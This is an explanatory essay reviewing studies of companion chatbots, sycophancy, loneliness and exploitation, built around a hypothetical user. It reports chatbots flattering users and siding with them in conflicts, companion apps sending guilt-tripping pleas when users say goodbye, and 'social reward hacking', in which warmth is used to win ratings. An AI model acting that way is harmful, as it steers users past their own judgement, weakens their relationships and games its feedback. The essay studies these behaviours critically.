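Before Kirk and colleagues' trial began, 33% of participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Heavy users of AI and younger people were more likely to have done this. The odds fell by about 2% with each year of age, so they were roughly 45% lower at age 50 than at 20. The people who seek such conversations aren't necessarily the ones harmed by them.

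Adolescents are an obvious concern because, according to *Neural Reactivity to Social Reward*, they are especially sensitive to approval from peers. The paper also describes a theory that brain differences make some adolescents more open to both the harms and the benefits of their social surroundings. A shy teenager might thus gain more than others from encouragement and also suffer more from its misuse. But a chatbot isn't a peer, and Kirk and colleagues studied only adults, so their results don't show how strongly teenagers respond to chatbots.

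Clinicians see people whom studies of the general public rarely include. In April 2026 the American Psychological Association surveyed 1,242 licensed psychologists in the United States, according to Health Populi's *Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026). Of these, 97% believed that chatbots could inadvertently reinforce harmful behaviour. According to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, 77% reported that patients were using AI.

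Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking* reports that, in the same survey, 68% of psychologists said patients had felt validated by chatbots, 36% that patients had become dependent on one, and 15% that patients had developed distorted thinking or delusions. Many also said patients had positive exchanges with chatbots or used them to reinforce healthy ways of coping.

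These are percentages of psychologists, and the percentages of patients could be far smaller. If each psychologist saw 50 patients and 36% of psychologists had one dependent patient each, fewer than 1% of patients would be dependent. Mega Doctor News' *Patients Increasingly Use Chatbots as Therapists, Psychologists Report* reports that the association invited more than 22,000 psychologists, so fewer than 6% took part, and those with a worrying case may have been more likely to respond. The survey is good evidence that clinicians are meeting such cases, but it doesn't show how common they are, or whether the chatbot caused the problem or attracted people who already had it.

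### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Robinson and Berridge use "addiction" for intense urges that persist despite terrible consequences, often in people who sincerely want to stop. Neither four-week trial shows urges like these. Kirk and colleagues' participants talked to the chatbot for a few minutes a day, suffered no measurable harm from its warmth, and weren't trying to give it up. Kirk and colleagues think "displacement" may be a better description, meaning that time with a chatbot crowds out sleep, exercise or friends. They also note that a larger dose of an addictive drug usually deepens dependence, whereas people became less attached to the warmest version of the chatbot than to the moderately warm one.

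"Dependence" is a fairer word for what some users and clinicians describe, as long as it doesn't imply a disease. People depend on friends and glasses without being ill, and Anna's reliance on the chatbot should be judged by whether it leaves her better or worse off.

A small minority of users could still become addicted, and average results would probably miss them. Even among people who try heroin, only 25 to 40% become addicted, according to Robinson and Berridge. If a warm chatbot could addict one user in a hundred, a trial of 2,000 people would include about 20 susceptible people, spread across five versions of the chatbot. Four weeks might also be too short for their addiction to develop. At the same rate, millions of people could become addicted among hundreds of millions of users.

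## What validation does to judgement and to relationships

Validation could harm Anna without making her unhappy. If a chatbot keeps telling her that she was right about her brother, she might feel fine and never apologise to him. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on wellbeing or loneliness, but their trial didn't test whether people became worse judges of their own quarrels.

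### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models approved of what a user had done. They used 3,027 requests for advice that people on Reddit or professional columnists had answered, and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. They also used 2,000 posts in which people asked a Reddit forum whether they had behaved badly in a conflict, and the forum decided that they had.

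In one post, someone had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree because the park had no bins. The top commenter replied that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

| Material | Models approved | People approved |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 87% | 39% |
| Posts whose author the forum had judged to be at fault | 51% | 0%, because the researchers chose only such posts |
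| Statements about harmful acts | 47% | No comparison |

In the paper's chart, models affirmed users who wanted advice 87% of the time, 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39%. This comparison is more informative than the paper's main figure, that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". The 49% appears to be the average of differences of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points, but the human rate is zero in one set of data because of how the cases were selected, and missing from another. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported that a chatbot is 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm a user's point of view. Taken literally, that would raise the human rate of 39% to about 58%, well below the 87% in the chart.

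Even that comparison leaves out most of the replies, because it counts only those that openly approved or disapproved. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same paper, reports that 57 to 86% of replies to the advice requests took no explicit stance, depending on the model, as did 68% of the human replies. Of all replies, the models openly approved in about 25% and openly disapproved in 3%, while people approved in 12% and disapproved in 19%. The gap therefore comes at least as much from the models criticising less as from their approving more.

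The 51% for the forum posts is also hard to interpret, because the researchers allowed the models only two answers, at fault or not at fault, and a model choosing at random would have sided with the user half the time. The figure shows that models often missed wrongdoing that people saw, but on its own it doesn't show that they favoured the user. When the models could answer freely, they approved in 56% of the replies that took a stance. Dana Calacci, who studies the social effects of AI, told Scientific American that changing the pronouns or tone of such posts can flip a model's verdict. She thinks the true rate may be higher, though if verdicts flip that easily, it could also be lower.

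The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, so the rates may not describe current chatbots.

### Conviction and apology

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to find out how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum. In one dispute, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at the home of his brother, whose wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. Some participants read a reply saying he had done nothing wrong, and others read one saying he had been inconsiderate. In the third experiment, people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight exchanges with a version of GPT-4o that either took their side or took the opposite view.

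Afterwards everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change their behaviour. The table shows the average rating for people who had received approval minus the average for people who had received criticism.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, supposed author varied (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
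|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when the conflict was real, perhaps because people had already made up their minds. But their willingness to make amends was still half a point lower after one short conversation, which is a noticeable change.

People who had imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval. This is the closest the experiments come to measuring behaviour, but nobody sent the messages and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

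Participants preferred the approving replies. Those who discussed a real conflict trusted the approving version 8 to 9% more than the critical one, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The researchers didn't check whether anyone did. Even so, the results suggest that ratings collected at the end of a conversation will favour the approving version, which leaves people less inclined to apologise.

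The researchers also varied the tone of the reply and whether people believed a human or an AI had written it. A friendlier tone had no significant effect on people's judgement of the conflict. People trusted the supposed human more and were keener to return to them, but the effect of approval on their judgement did not differ significantly between the supposed human and the AI. Anna may therefore trust a chatbot's opinion less than her friend's and still come away more convinced that she was right.

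One likely reason is that the approving version rarely mentioned anyone else's perspective. In the live conversations, it did so in fewer than 10% of its replies, while the critical version did so much more often. People didn't seem to notice the omission. In written comments, 7% of those who received approval described the chatbot as objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% of those who received criticism.

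### Approval compared with criticism

The critical version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The experiments therefore compared a chatbot that always took the user's side with one that never did, rather than with one that was merely candid.

In the live experiment, people who received approval rated themselves at about 5.2 for being in the right, and those who received criticism at about 4.2. Without a neutral condition, it is hard to say whether approval or criticism changed people's minds. Criticism accounts for the whole difference if people would have given themselves 5.2 without talking to anyone, and approval does if they would have given themselves 4.2. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and say that readers often took neutral replies as approval anyway.

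*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. The team includes Cheng and the three researchers who had trained language models to sound warm. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot did. In a three-week trial by the same team, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people whose chatbot challenged them, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one.

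These results suggest that criticism produced a good part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found. Approval may still affect apologies, because blaming someone else and being willing to apologise are separate. Anna might think no worse of her brother after talking to the chatbot and still feel less need to ring him.

Becoming more convinced that you are right isn't always a mistake. For the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues sought ambiguous conflicts in which reasonable people could support either side. Some participants had presumably done nothing wrong, and a chatbot instructed to condemn them could have persuaded them to apologise needlessly. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that validation worsens judgement, because outside readers had found the person at fault, although people may care less about being fair when the quarrel isn't their own.

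### Becoming more certain without learning more

A chatbot can also mislead people without praising them, by choosing examples that fit what they already believe. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that this would mislead even a perfectly rational person who didn't know how the chatbot had chosen the examples.

Suppose someone is trying to discover a hidden rule for sequences of numbers. She suspects that each number is two more than the last, but the real rule is that all the numbers are even. At first she thinks the two rules equally likely. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that one in five sequences of even numbers also goes up in twos. If the examples are random, a sequence that goes up in twos is five times as likely under her rule as under the real one, so it should make her more confident:

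new odds of her rule = old odds × (1 ÷ 0.2) = old odds × 5

After three such examples, the odds are 125 to 1 and she is 99% sure of a rule that is false. Her reasoning would be sound if the examples were random. But if the chatbot chose them because they fit her guess, she would have seen sequences that go up in twos whichever rule was true. The examples would then be no evidence for her rule, and she should still be at 50%.

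The experiment that tested this gave people examples of number sequences over three rounds. Among people using an unmodified GPT model, confidence in the rule they had guessed rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Their results were indistinguishable from those of people whose chatbot had instructions to confirm their guesses. When people instead saw random sequences that fitted the real rule, 29.5% of them discovered it, nearly five times the rate with the unmodified chatbot.

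A number puzzle has no emotional stakes, and most people failed to find the rule even with random examples. But the same process could easily happen in a family quarrel. If Anna asks whether her brother is selfish, a chatbot could help her recall five occasions when he was. Even if all five memories were accurate, she would have learned little about him, because she never looked for the times he was generous.

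Something similar may happen in politics. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Steve Rathje and others, which found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people's political views more extreme. Judging by its title, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, the study also found that sycophantic AI made people more overconfident. The evidence on people's opinion of themselves is less consistent. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether three weeks of affirmation made people rate themselves more favourably than the average person, and found no significant effect.

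### The case for social friction

Other people normally correct some of these mistakes. Anna's brother walked out when she called him selfish in front of his children, which can teach her that the remark hurt him. Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wrote *In defense of social friction*, a commentary in *Science* on Cheng and colleagues' paper. She uses "friction" to mean the discomfort of dealing with people who disagree or take offence. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," she told *Scientific American*. She argues that the less real feedback people get, the less they know how to deal with others.

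Perry's argument fits the research on prediction errors, because a hurt silence surprises someone who expected approval, and a chatbot that approves of everything never surprises them this way.

Friction can also teach the wrong lesson. A child whose classmates bully them for being clever may learn only to stop answering questions. For someone like that, a kind reply from a chatbot could usefully correct what the people around them say. Perry's argument is strongest when other people's reactions are fair, and Anna may find it hard to tell whether the reactions she gets are fair.

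Using a flattering chatbot doesn't in itself reduce the friction people get from each other. If Anna talks to one for ten minutes and then has dinner with her family, she will get as much friction from them as before. Perry's concern applies only if the chatbot changes how much people talk to each other or how much they value those conversations.

### Support from a chatbot and support from friends

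Ibrahim and colleagues investigated this in five studies with 3,075 people, not counting the 1,099 in the study of blame. They used GPT-4o throughout and gave the sycophantic and neutral versions the same instructions about tone. The sycophantic version agreed with users and supported their reasoning. For the neutral version, a second program removed any validating language from each reply before the user saw it.

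They report most results as d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people within a group vary). By convention, researchers call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

In one study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. In another, 391 people discussed a problem with the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot and rated the support they got.

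| Kind of support | Wanted more from a close person than from an AI (d) | Got more from the sycophantic chatbot than from the neutral one (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional: understanding and care | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem: validation and recognition of strengths | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do next | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information: practical advice and new perspectives | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

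So people mainly want understanding and validation from their friends and family, and sycophancy adds both to a chatbot's replies without adding any detectable information. The second study had no human listener, though, so it doesn't show that the chatbot's support was as good as a friend's. Removing all validating language may also have removed ordinary sympathy, such as telling Anna that the evening sounds painful. If so, part of the sycophantic version's advantage comes from kindness rather than agreement.

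Another 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, discussed their problem with one of the two chatbots, and then said how they expected a conversation with that person to go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make the person understand them (d = 0.18, p = 0.03). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26, p = 0.002).

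Both effects are small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.18 means that a random person from the sycophantic group would expect more effort than a random person from the neutral group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effort ratings are also only expectations, and nobody checked whether the participants later had the conversation. The feeling of having said enough could matter more in practice than the expected effort, because Anna might not ring her friend at all if she no longer feels the need.

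### Three weeks of affirmation

The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems, which they picked from 16 prompts. The prompts described people doing or considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical agreement could do harm.

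People who used the sycophantic chatbot still preferred to take a personal problem to friends and family rather than to the AI, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group (d = 0.19). This was one of four main outcomes that the researchers had chosen in advance. Sycophancy had no significant effect on the other three, which were how well people felt other humans understood them, how ready they were to admit that they might be wrong, and how favourably they compared themselves with others.

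The result behind the paper's title is weaker. People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20, p = 0.022 after correction for multiple comparisons). Satisfaction was a planned but exploratory outcome, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. People without a chatbot didn't complete the weekly surveys that measured satisfaction, so it is unclear whether the sycophantic chatbot made people less satisfied or the neutral one made them more so.

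The time people spent with others did not differ significantly (d = −0.03), so if affirmation did any harm, it was to how they felt about being with others.

Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction was lower because people compared the humans in their lives with the chatbot. In the neutral group, people felt that the humans in their lives understood them 0.56 points better than the chatbot did. In the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13 points, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. On this account, Anna's friend would seem less understanding because the chatbot now seems to understand her almost as well. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't randomise how understood people felt. A bad week with friends could by itself lower someone's ratings of both their friends' understanding and their own satisfaction.

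The sycophantic chatbot could also affect relationships through its advice. People said they were more likely to act on its suggestions, which were more self-focused and less considerate of others than those from the other versions.

Many people choose affirmation when they can. In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without knowing which was which, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one to continue with, compared with 33% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who picked another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. The other 45% picked one of the other two versions, even though they had only three exchanges in which to judge.

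### Why feeling understood rose in one trial and fell in another

Over the three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, whereas people in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial felt less and less understood by their chatbots. The trials differed in several ways that could explain the opposite results.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
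| What the researchers varied | Agreement with the user | Warmth, humour, claims of feeling and self-disclosure |
| Topics | Personal problems, which people picked from a list | Personal matters or UK policy, assigned at random |
| Conversations | 12 in three weeks | One every weekday for four weeks |
| Memory of earlier conversations | None | Varied at random |
| Language model | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
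| Feeling understood | Rose slightly, fastest with the sycophantic version | Fell in all groups, faster with more warmth |

People may tire of a warm manner faster than they tire of agreement. By the fifteenth conversation, they have already heard the jokes and the claims of feeling, but a reply that supports their side of a new problem still addresses something new. This would explain why the feeling fell fastest with Kirk and colleagues' warmest versions.

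The chatbot's agreement can't be the whole explanation, because feeling understood also rose slightly in Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral group, where the chatbot neither agreed nor disagreed. Something both groups shared must have contributed. People who choose a personal problem to discuss give a chatbot more to understand than people told to discuss government policy. GPT-4o may also have understood the problems better than the older Llama model did. Dropout may have contributed too, since about 16% of people with a chatbot did not complete all 12 sessions, and those who felt misunderstood may have left first. The researchers' statistical method accounts for missing answers only if people's reasons for leaving show up in the answers they did give.

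The two trials agree on more important points. People felt more understood by the friendlier or more agreeable chatbot than by the alternative, but their emotional wellbeing was no better. Between people, feeling understood usually goes with closer relationships and greater willingness to admit error. Ibrahim and colleagues found neither benefit. As the argument's fourth premise predicts, people felt increasingly understood, and little else improved.

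### Users who say it helps

In 2023 Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano compared regular users of companion chatbots with people who didn't use them. The users said their relationships with the chatbots were good for their social lives, while non-users expected such relationships to be harmful. Some users described the chatbot as a safe and reliable partner for conversation.

Some of the Reddit users Noshin and colleagues studied worried that constant validation makes people feel justified in cutting off friends or relatives. Others valued ChatGPT as an accessible form of therapy, and a few defended its affirming manner by citing established principles of psychotherapy. Good therapists do often begin by accepting a client's feelings, but unlike a chatbot that affirms every view, they also decide when to stop.

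Users know things about their own lives that a seven-point scale can't capture, and non-users are mostly guessing. But people who find a companion chatbot unhelpful tend to give it up, so a survey of regular users will miss them. Users may also be poor judges of the harms that Cheng and colleagues studied. People don't notice when they have become too sure of being right, and participants who received approval thought they had been given better advice.

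Affirmation might also help some people and harm others. Someone with no confidant would presumably gain more from it, and someone like Anna, who has a friend who listens and a brother she could ring, would have more to lose. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for such a difference in their three-week trial, but the strength of people's social networks made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. However, the participants were members of the public who had signed up for paid online research, and probably few of them were as isolated as the people who rely on a chatbot for company.

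## When giving validation is exploitation, and what designers can do

People who eat cake already have what they are enjoying, but the pleasure of approval is normally a sign of something else. When Anna's friend approves of her, her pleasure is usually a reliable sign that somebody thinks well of her and would probably help if she asked. When a chatbot approves of her, she may feel the same pleasure even though nobody thinks well of her. This difference matters because, even if all four premises are true, the chatbot's developer can still claim to be no worse than a baker whose customers eat too much cake.

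That difference suggests four conditions for exploitation:

1. The system triggers a response that normally tracks another person's regard.
2. That regard is absent.
3. The behaviour exists because it triggers the response, whether a developer chose it or training selected it.
4. The user ends up worse off, or the system steers her past her own judgement.

All four conditions have to hold. An ordinary baker meets neither of the conditions about regard. He would meet all four if he pretended to be fond of lonely customers to sell them cakes they couldn't afford.

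### Five test cases

| Case | Triggers the response to regard? | Regard absent? | Exists because it triggers the response? | Worse off, or steered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher praises a good essay | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| A paid therapist listens | Yes | Usually not | Partly | Usually not |
| A novel makes a reader feel understood | Somewhat | Yes | Partly | Usually not |
| A bot comforts a lonely person who knows it is a bot | Yes | Yes | Probably | Depends on the outcome |
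| A companion app begs the user not to leave | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |

The teacher may praise the essay partly to encourage the pupil, but she also thinks it is good. If she called every essay brilliant to get good ratings from her pupils, and they stopped improving, she would be exploiting them. The definition therefore applies equally to people and machines.

A therapist can care about a client even though she is paid, and a good therapist works towards the day when the client no longer needs her. A therapist who faked concern to prolong the treatment and collect more fees would meet all four conditions.

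A novel's characters are fictional, so they can't care about anyone, and publishers favour books that move people. But readers are rarely worse off for it. A novel also has the same words for every reader, so it can't adapt to keep a particular person reading.

Exploitation is hard to judge when the user is lonely. Knowing that she is talking to a bot doesn't provide the regard that is missing, and the developer probably gave the bot a caring manner because users respond to it. Whether the bot exploits her then depends on how it affects her life.

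### When the app asks the user to stay

The companion app is the clearest of the five cases, because the user has just expressed her own judgement by saying goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app and judged which were emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty.

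The share of manipulative replies averaged 37.4% across five of the six apps, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced none. No real users took part in this test, although the abstract describes "1,200 real farewells". The abstract also gives the rate as 37%, but that leaves out Flourish, and the rate across all 1,200 replies was 31%.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered in one of six ways. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

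| Jessie's answer to the farewell | Messages people then sent | Seconds they stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Wished them a calm and peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
| Claimed to exist only for them and begged them to stay | 0.93 | 42 |
| Objected that they were leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Complained of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Described grabbing them by the arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Mentioned one more thing to say before they went | 3.60 | 98 |

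The paper's headline figure is that manipulation raises engagement "by up to 14×". This comes from the last row and counts only the increase, (3.60 − 0.23) ÷ 0.23, which is between 14 and 15. Part of that increase is ordinary conversation, because almost any polite person will answer someone who has one more thing to say, whereas a wish for a peaceful day ends the exchange.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint of one more thing raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but didn't change how much people expected to enjoy continuing, so expected enjoyment wasn't why they stayed. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that had continued in the first experiment. In 75% of them, the person had repeated that they wanted to leave, and many people kept replying just to be polite.

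These results show steering, though it took up at most about 80 seconds of a person's time. The most effective tactic, making people curious with an unfinished remark, isn't the best example of exploitation, because that curiosity has little to do with being valued. "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" directly imitates regard, but it held people for less than half as long.

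De Freitas and colleagues also say they don't know whether the apps reply this way because of training, developers' instructions or something else. Companies that earn money from advertising or subscriptions have a motive to keep people talking. But Chai carries advertisements and had the lowest rate of the five apps, so the business model can't be the whole explanation.

Cruder tactics may drive customers away. When 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges, a companion's plea that it "needed" the user raised their stated intention to stop using the app from 46 to 70 out of 100. The hint of one more thing did not raise it, even though people recognised the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that listens to complaints would therefore remove the pleas but keep the hints.

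### Whether intent is needed

The definition of exploitation still applies if nobody at the company decided that the app should beg, because it depends on why the behaviour exists, not on what anyone intended. A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest makes calls that sound like a whole brood, and the warblers work hard to feed it. The chick doesn't plan to deceive them, but its calls evolved because they work on warblers, and biologists readily call this exploitation. Training on approval can select for flattery in much the same way, even when raters only slightly prefer to be agreed with.

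Whether exploitation is happening is a separate question from who is to blame for it, so a chick or a chatbot could exploit someone even if neither can do wrong. A developer who couldn't have foreseen a chatbot's flattery may be blameless at first, but once the developer knows about it, leaving it in place is a choice. That is why it matters that OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days.

### Whether consent removes the charge

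Anna knows that the chatbot is a machine and chooses to open it, so she isn't deceived about what it is. But her consent covers only what she knows, and she may not know that training favoured replies that take her side.

Consent is also weaker when the product changes the person who gave it. Someone who agrees to try a chatbot hasn't obviously agreed to become fond of it. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people with warm chatbots came to see them as more like a friend and less like a tool than people with cold ones did, by 14.5 points out of 100. They also believed more strongly that AI systems are conscious, by 4.9 points, though a single conversation had no detectable effect on that belief.

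People consent to things that will change them, such as going to university or having children. Their consent matters because they have some idea of what to expect and, at least with university, can stop. A developer could likewise tell users what a month of daily conversation tends to do to people. A user who says goodbye is withdrawing her consent for the evening, so it is hard to defend a message pleading with her to stay by pointing out that she agreed to use the app.

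### The argument for socioaffective alignment

Kirk's trial followed a theoretical paper, *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025), that makes the strongest general case against these systems. In AI research, "alignment" means making a system pursue the goals that people want it to. Developers usually specify those goals and then use people's feedback to check whether the system meets them. Kirk and colleagues point out that this approach assumes people's goals and judgements stay fixed while the system learns.

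Over a long relationship, a chatbot that Anna talks to every night can change what she wants, perhaps to more evenings with the chatbot. It can also change how she judges its answers, because people judge advice more generously when it comes from someone they feel close to. The chatbot could then get better ratings by changing Anna than by helping her. "Socioaffective alignment" means making a system serve its user's goals while accounting for how the user and the system influence each other.

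They call one kind of failure "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to make more mess to clean up. In the social version, a system uses warmth, flattery or other social cues to get longer conversations, more personal information or higher ratings, while harming the user's long-term wellbeing. They think this may be most worrying when neither the company nor the user intends it, because then nobody is watching for it.

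Kirk and colleagues don't claim that the right design is obvious. A system may have to choose between what a user wants now and what will be good for her later. Its influence can help her decide or replace her own decision, and its company may relieve her loneliness or take the place of friends. Kirk and colleagues suggest helping users notice patterns that they wouldn't endorse on reflection, which partly explains what it means to steer someone past her own judgement. Anna would probably endorse a chatbot that calmed her down before she rang her brother, but she might not endorse one that left her too satisfied to ring him.

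The paper relies partly on brain research, including a supposed link between rejection and physical pain that some of its own proponents no longer accepted by 2014. But the argument only requires that a chatbot can change what people want and how they judge it, and the later trial gives direct evidence of both.

### The argument for comfort

Defenders of companion chatbots can reply that many users feel better, and that nobody else is entitled to dismiss their comfort. Controlled evidence supports the first claim. In one experiment from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), also led by De Freitas, people reported how lonely they felt before and after spending 15 minutes in different ways.

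| What people did | Loneliness before (0 to 100) | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to a chatbot, knowing it was one | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talked to another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watched YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 (not significant) |
| Did nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The known chatbot helped about as much as the human stranger. These groups had only 37 to 58 people each, because the researchers excluded about half of those they recruited, mostly for misreading a question about the survey. The results held when they put those people back in.

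In a larger experiment with 1,381 people, feeling heard accounted statistically for more of the reduction in loneliness than the chatbot's competence did. A caring chatbot reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, and an unemotional but capable assistant reduced it by 2.1. A bot that would only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion had no significant effect. People rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 for the caring chatbot, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited bot.

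The relief recurs, but there is little sign that it builds up over time. People who talked to a chatbot every day for a week felt an average of 5.9 points less lonely after each session. Their loneliness also fell gradually over the week, but it fell at least as fast in a comparison group that only filled in the daily questionnaire.

Trials that measure effects beyond the end of a conversation are less encouraging. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one in which 296 first-term students spent two weeks texting a random fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing a one-sentence diary entry each day. The chatbot did no better than the diary at reducing loneliness. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking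 to a Chatbot*.

That comparison may slightly favor the human partners. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the paired students had met briefly in person first, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also introduce someone to other people, but that is a real advantage of human partners, not a flaw in the trial. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared the companion app Replika with word games over 21 days and found no overall effect on people's social lives.

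*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports a four-week trial with nearly a thousand people. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out that holidays or the season caused both changes.

The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that a chatbot can't give people the sense of being known by another person because "in the end, there's nothing there". The short experiments show that people can feel heard without that sense. The two-week trial suggests that feeling heard for a few minutes a day isn't enough to make someone less lonely.

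Relief is worth having even if it lasts only an evening. People take painkillers that cure nothing, and it would be paternalistic to tell a lonely adult to give up a comfort she has chosen because it isn't human company. That advice is especially easy to give if you have friends to call. Users also don't seem to overrate the benefit. People asked to imagine a week of conversations with an AI predicted 4.4 points of relief per session, less than the 5.9 that others experienced.

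This is a strong objection to banning companion chatbots or forcing them all to be cold, but a much weaker one to changing how developers tune them. Somebody chose each chatbot's manner or the training that produced it, so a developer who makes one less flattering isn't interfering with a natural state of affairs. The evidence on loneliness doesn't justify unwarranted agreement either. Relief from loneliness was associated with feeling heard, and people can feel heard by someone who thinks they are wrong.

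Whether the lonely user is worse off also depends on the comparison. She is better off with the chatbot than with an empty evening, and probably worse off than if she had texted a fellow student. Leaving her better off than with nothing isn't enough to clear the developer of exploitation. A trader who charges a lost traveller his life savings for a bottle of water leaves him better off than he would be without it, but most people would still call that exploitation. A fairer comparison is with what the developer could readily have built instead. A bot that comforts her and lets her go doesn't exploit her. But the bot does exploit her if the developer could have provided the same comfort without discouraging her from seeing people, and kept the discouragement because it kept her talking.

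### Later ratings and better measures

People favour warmth and agreement when they rate a conversation right after it ends, so developers could ask them to rate it again after a week or a month. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, conversations about personal matters started out 2.6 points more engaging than conversations about policy. Averaged over the month, the personal conversations were no more engaging, and people rated them 4.3 points less helpful.

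Even a small change in ratings could matter a great deal. Suppose that 55% of people prefer the answer that takes Anna's side when they first read it, but only 48% still prefer it a month later. With the formula for preference training, a strength of β = 10 and even odds at the start, the model trained on later ratings would have these odds of affirming her:

(0.48 ÷ 0.52)^10 ≈ 0.45

It would affirm her 31% of the time. The model trained on immediate ratings would do so 88% of the time.

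Kirk and colleagues measured delayed opinions but did not train a model on them, which would be difficult. After a month, it is hard to know which of twenty conversations shaped a user's opinion. People who gave up on the chatbot won't answer, and people who have grown attached to it may answer too generously. Answers to a question about events, such as "Did you speak to your brother?", would be harder to bias than ratings, but they would reveal more private information.

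Developers also need a better measure of success than return visits or time spent. By those measures, the companion that grabbed people by the arm succeeded. Wellbeing is closer to what matters, but it is hard to measure precisely. A common rule of thumb is that comparing two versions of a product takes about 16 ÷ d² people per version, where d is the difference between the versions, measured in standard deviations. Detecting the difference of 0.06 in emotional health between personal and policy conversations would take about 4,400 people per version, or fewer if researchers measured everyone's wellbeing at the start. Recruiting that many people is easy for a company with millions of users but very hard for a small one.

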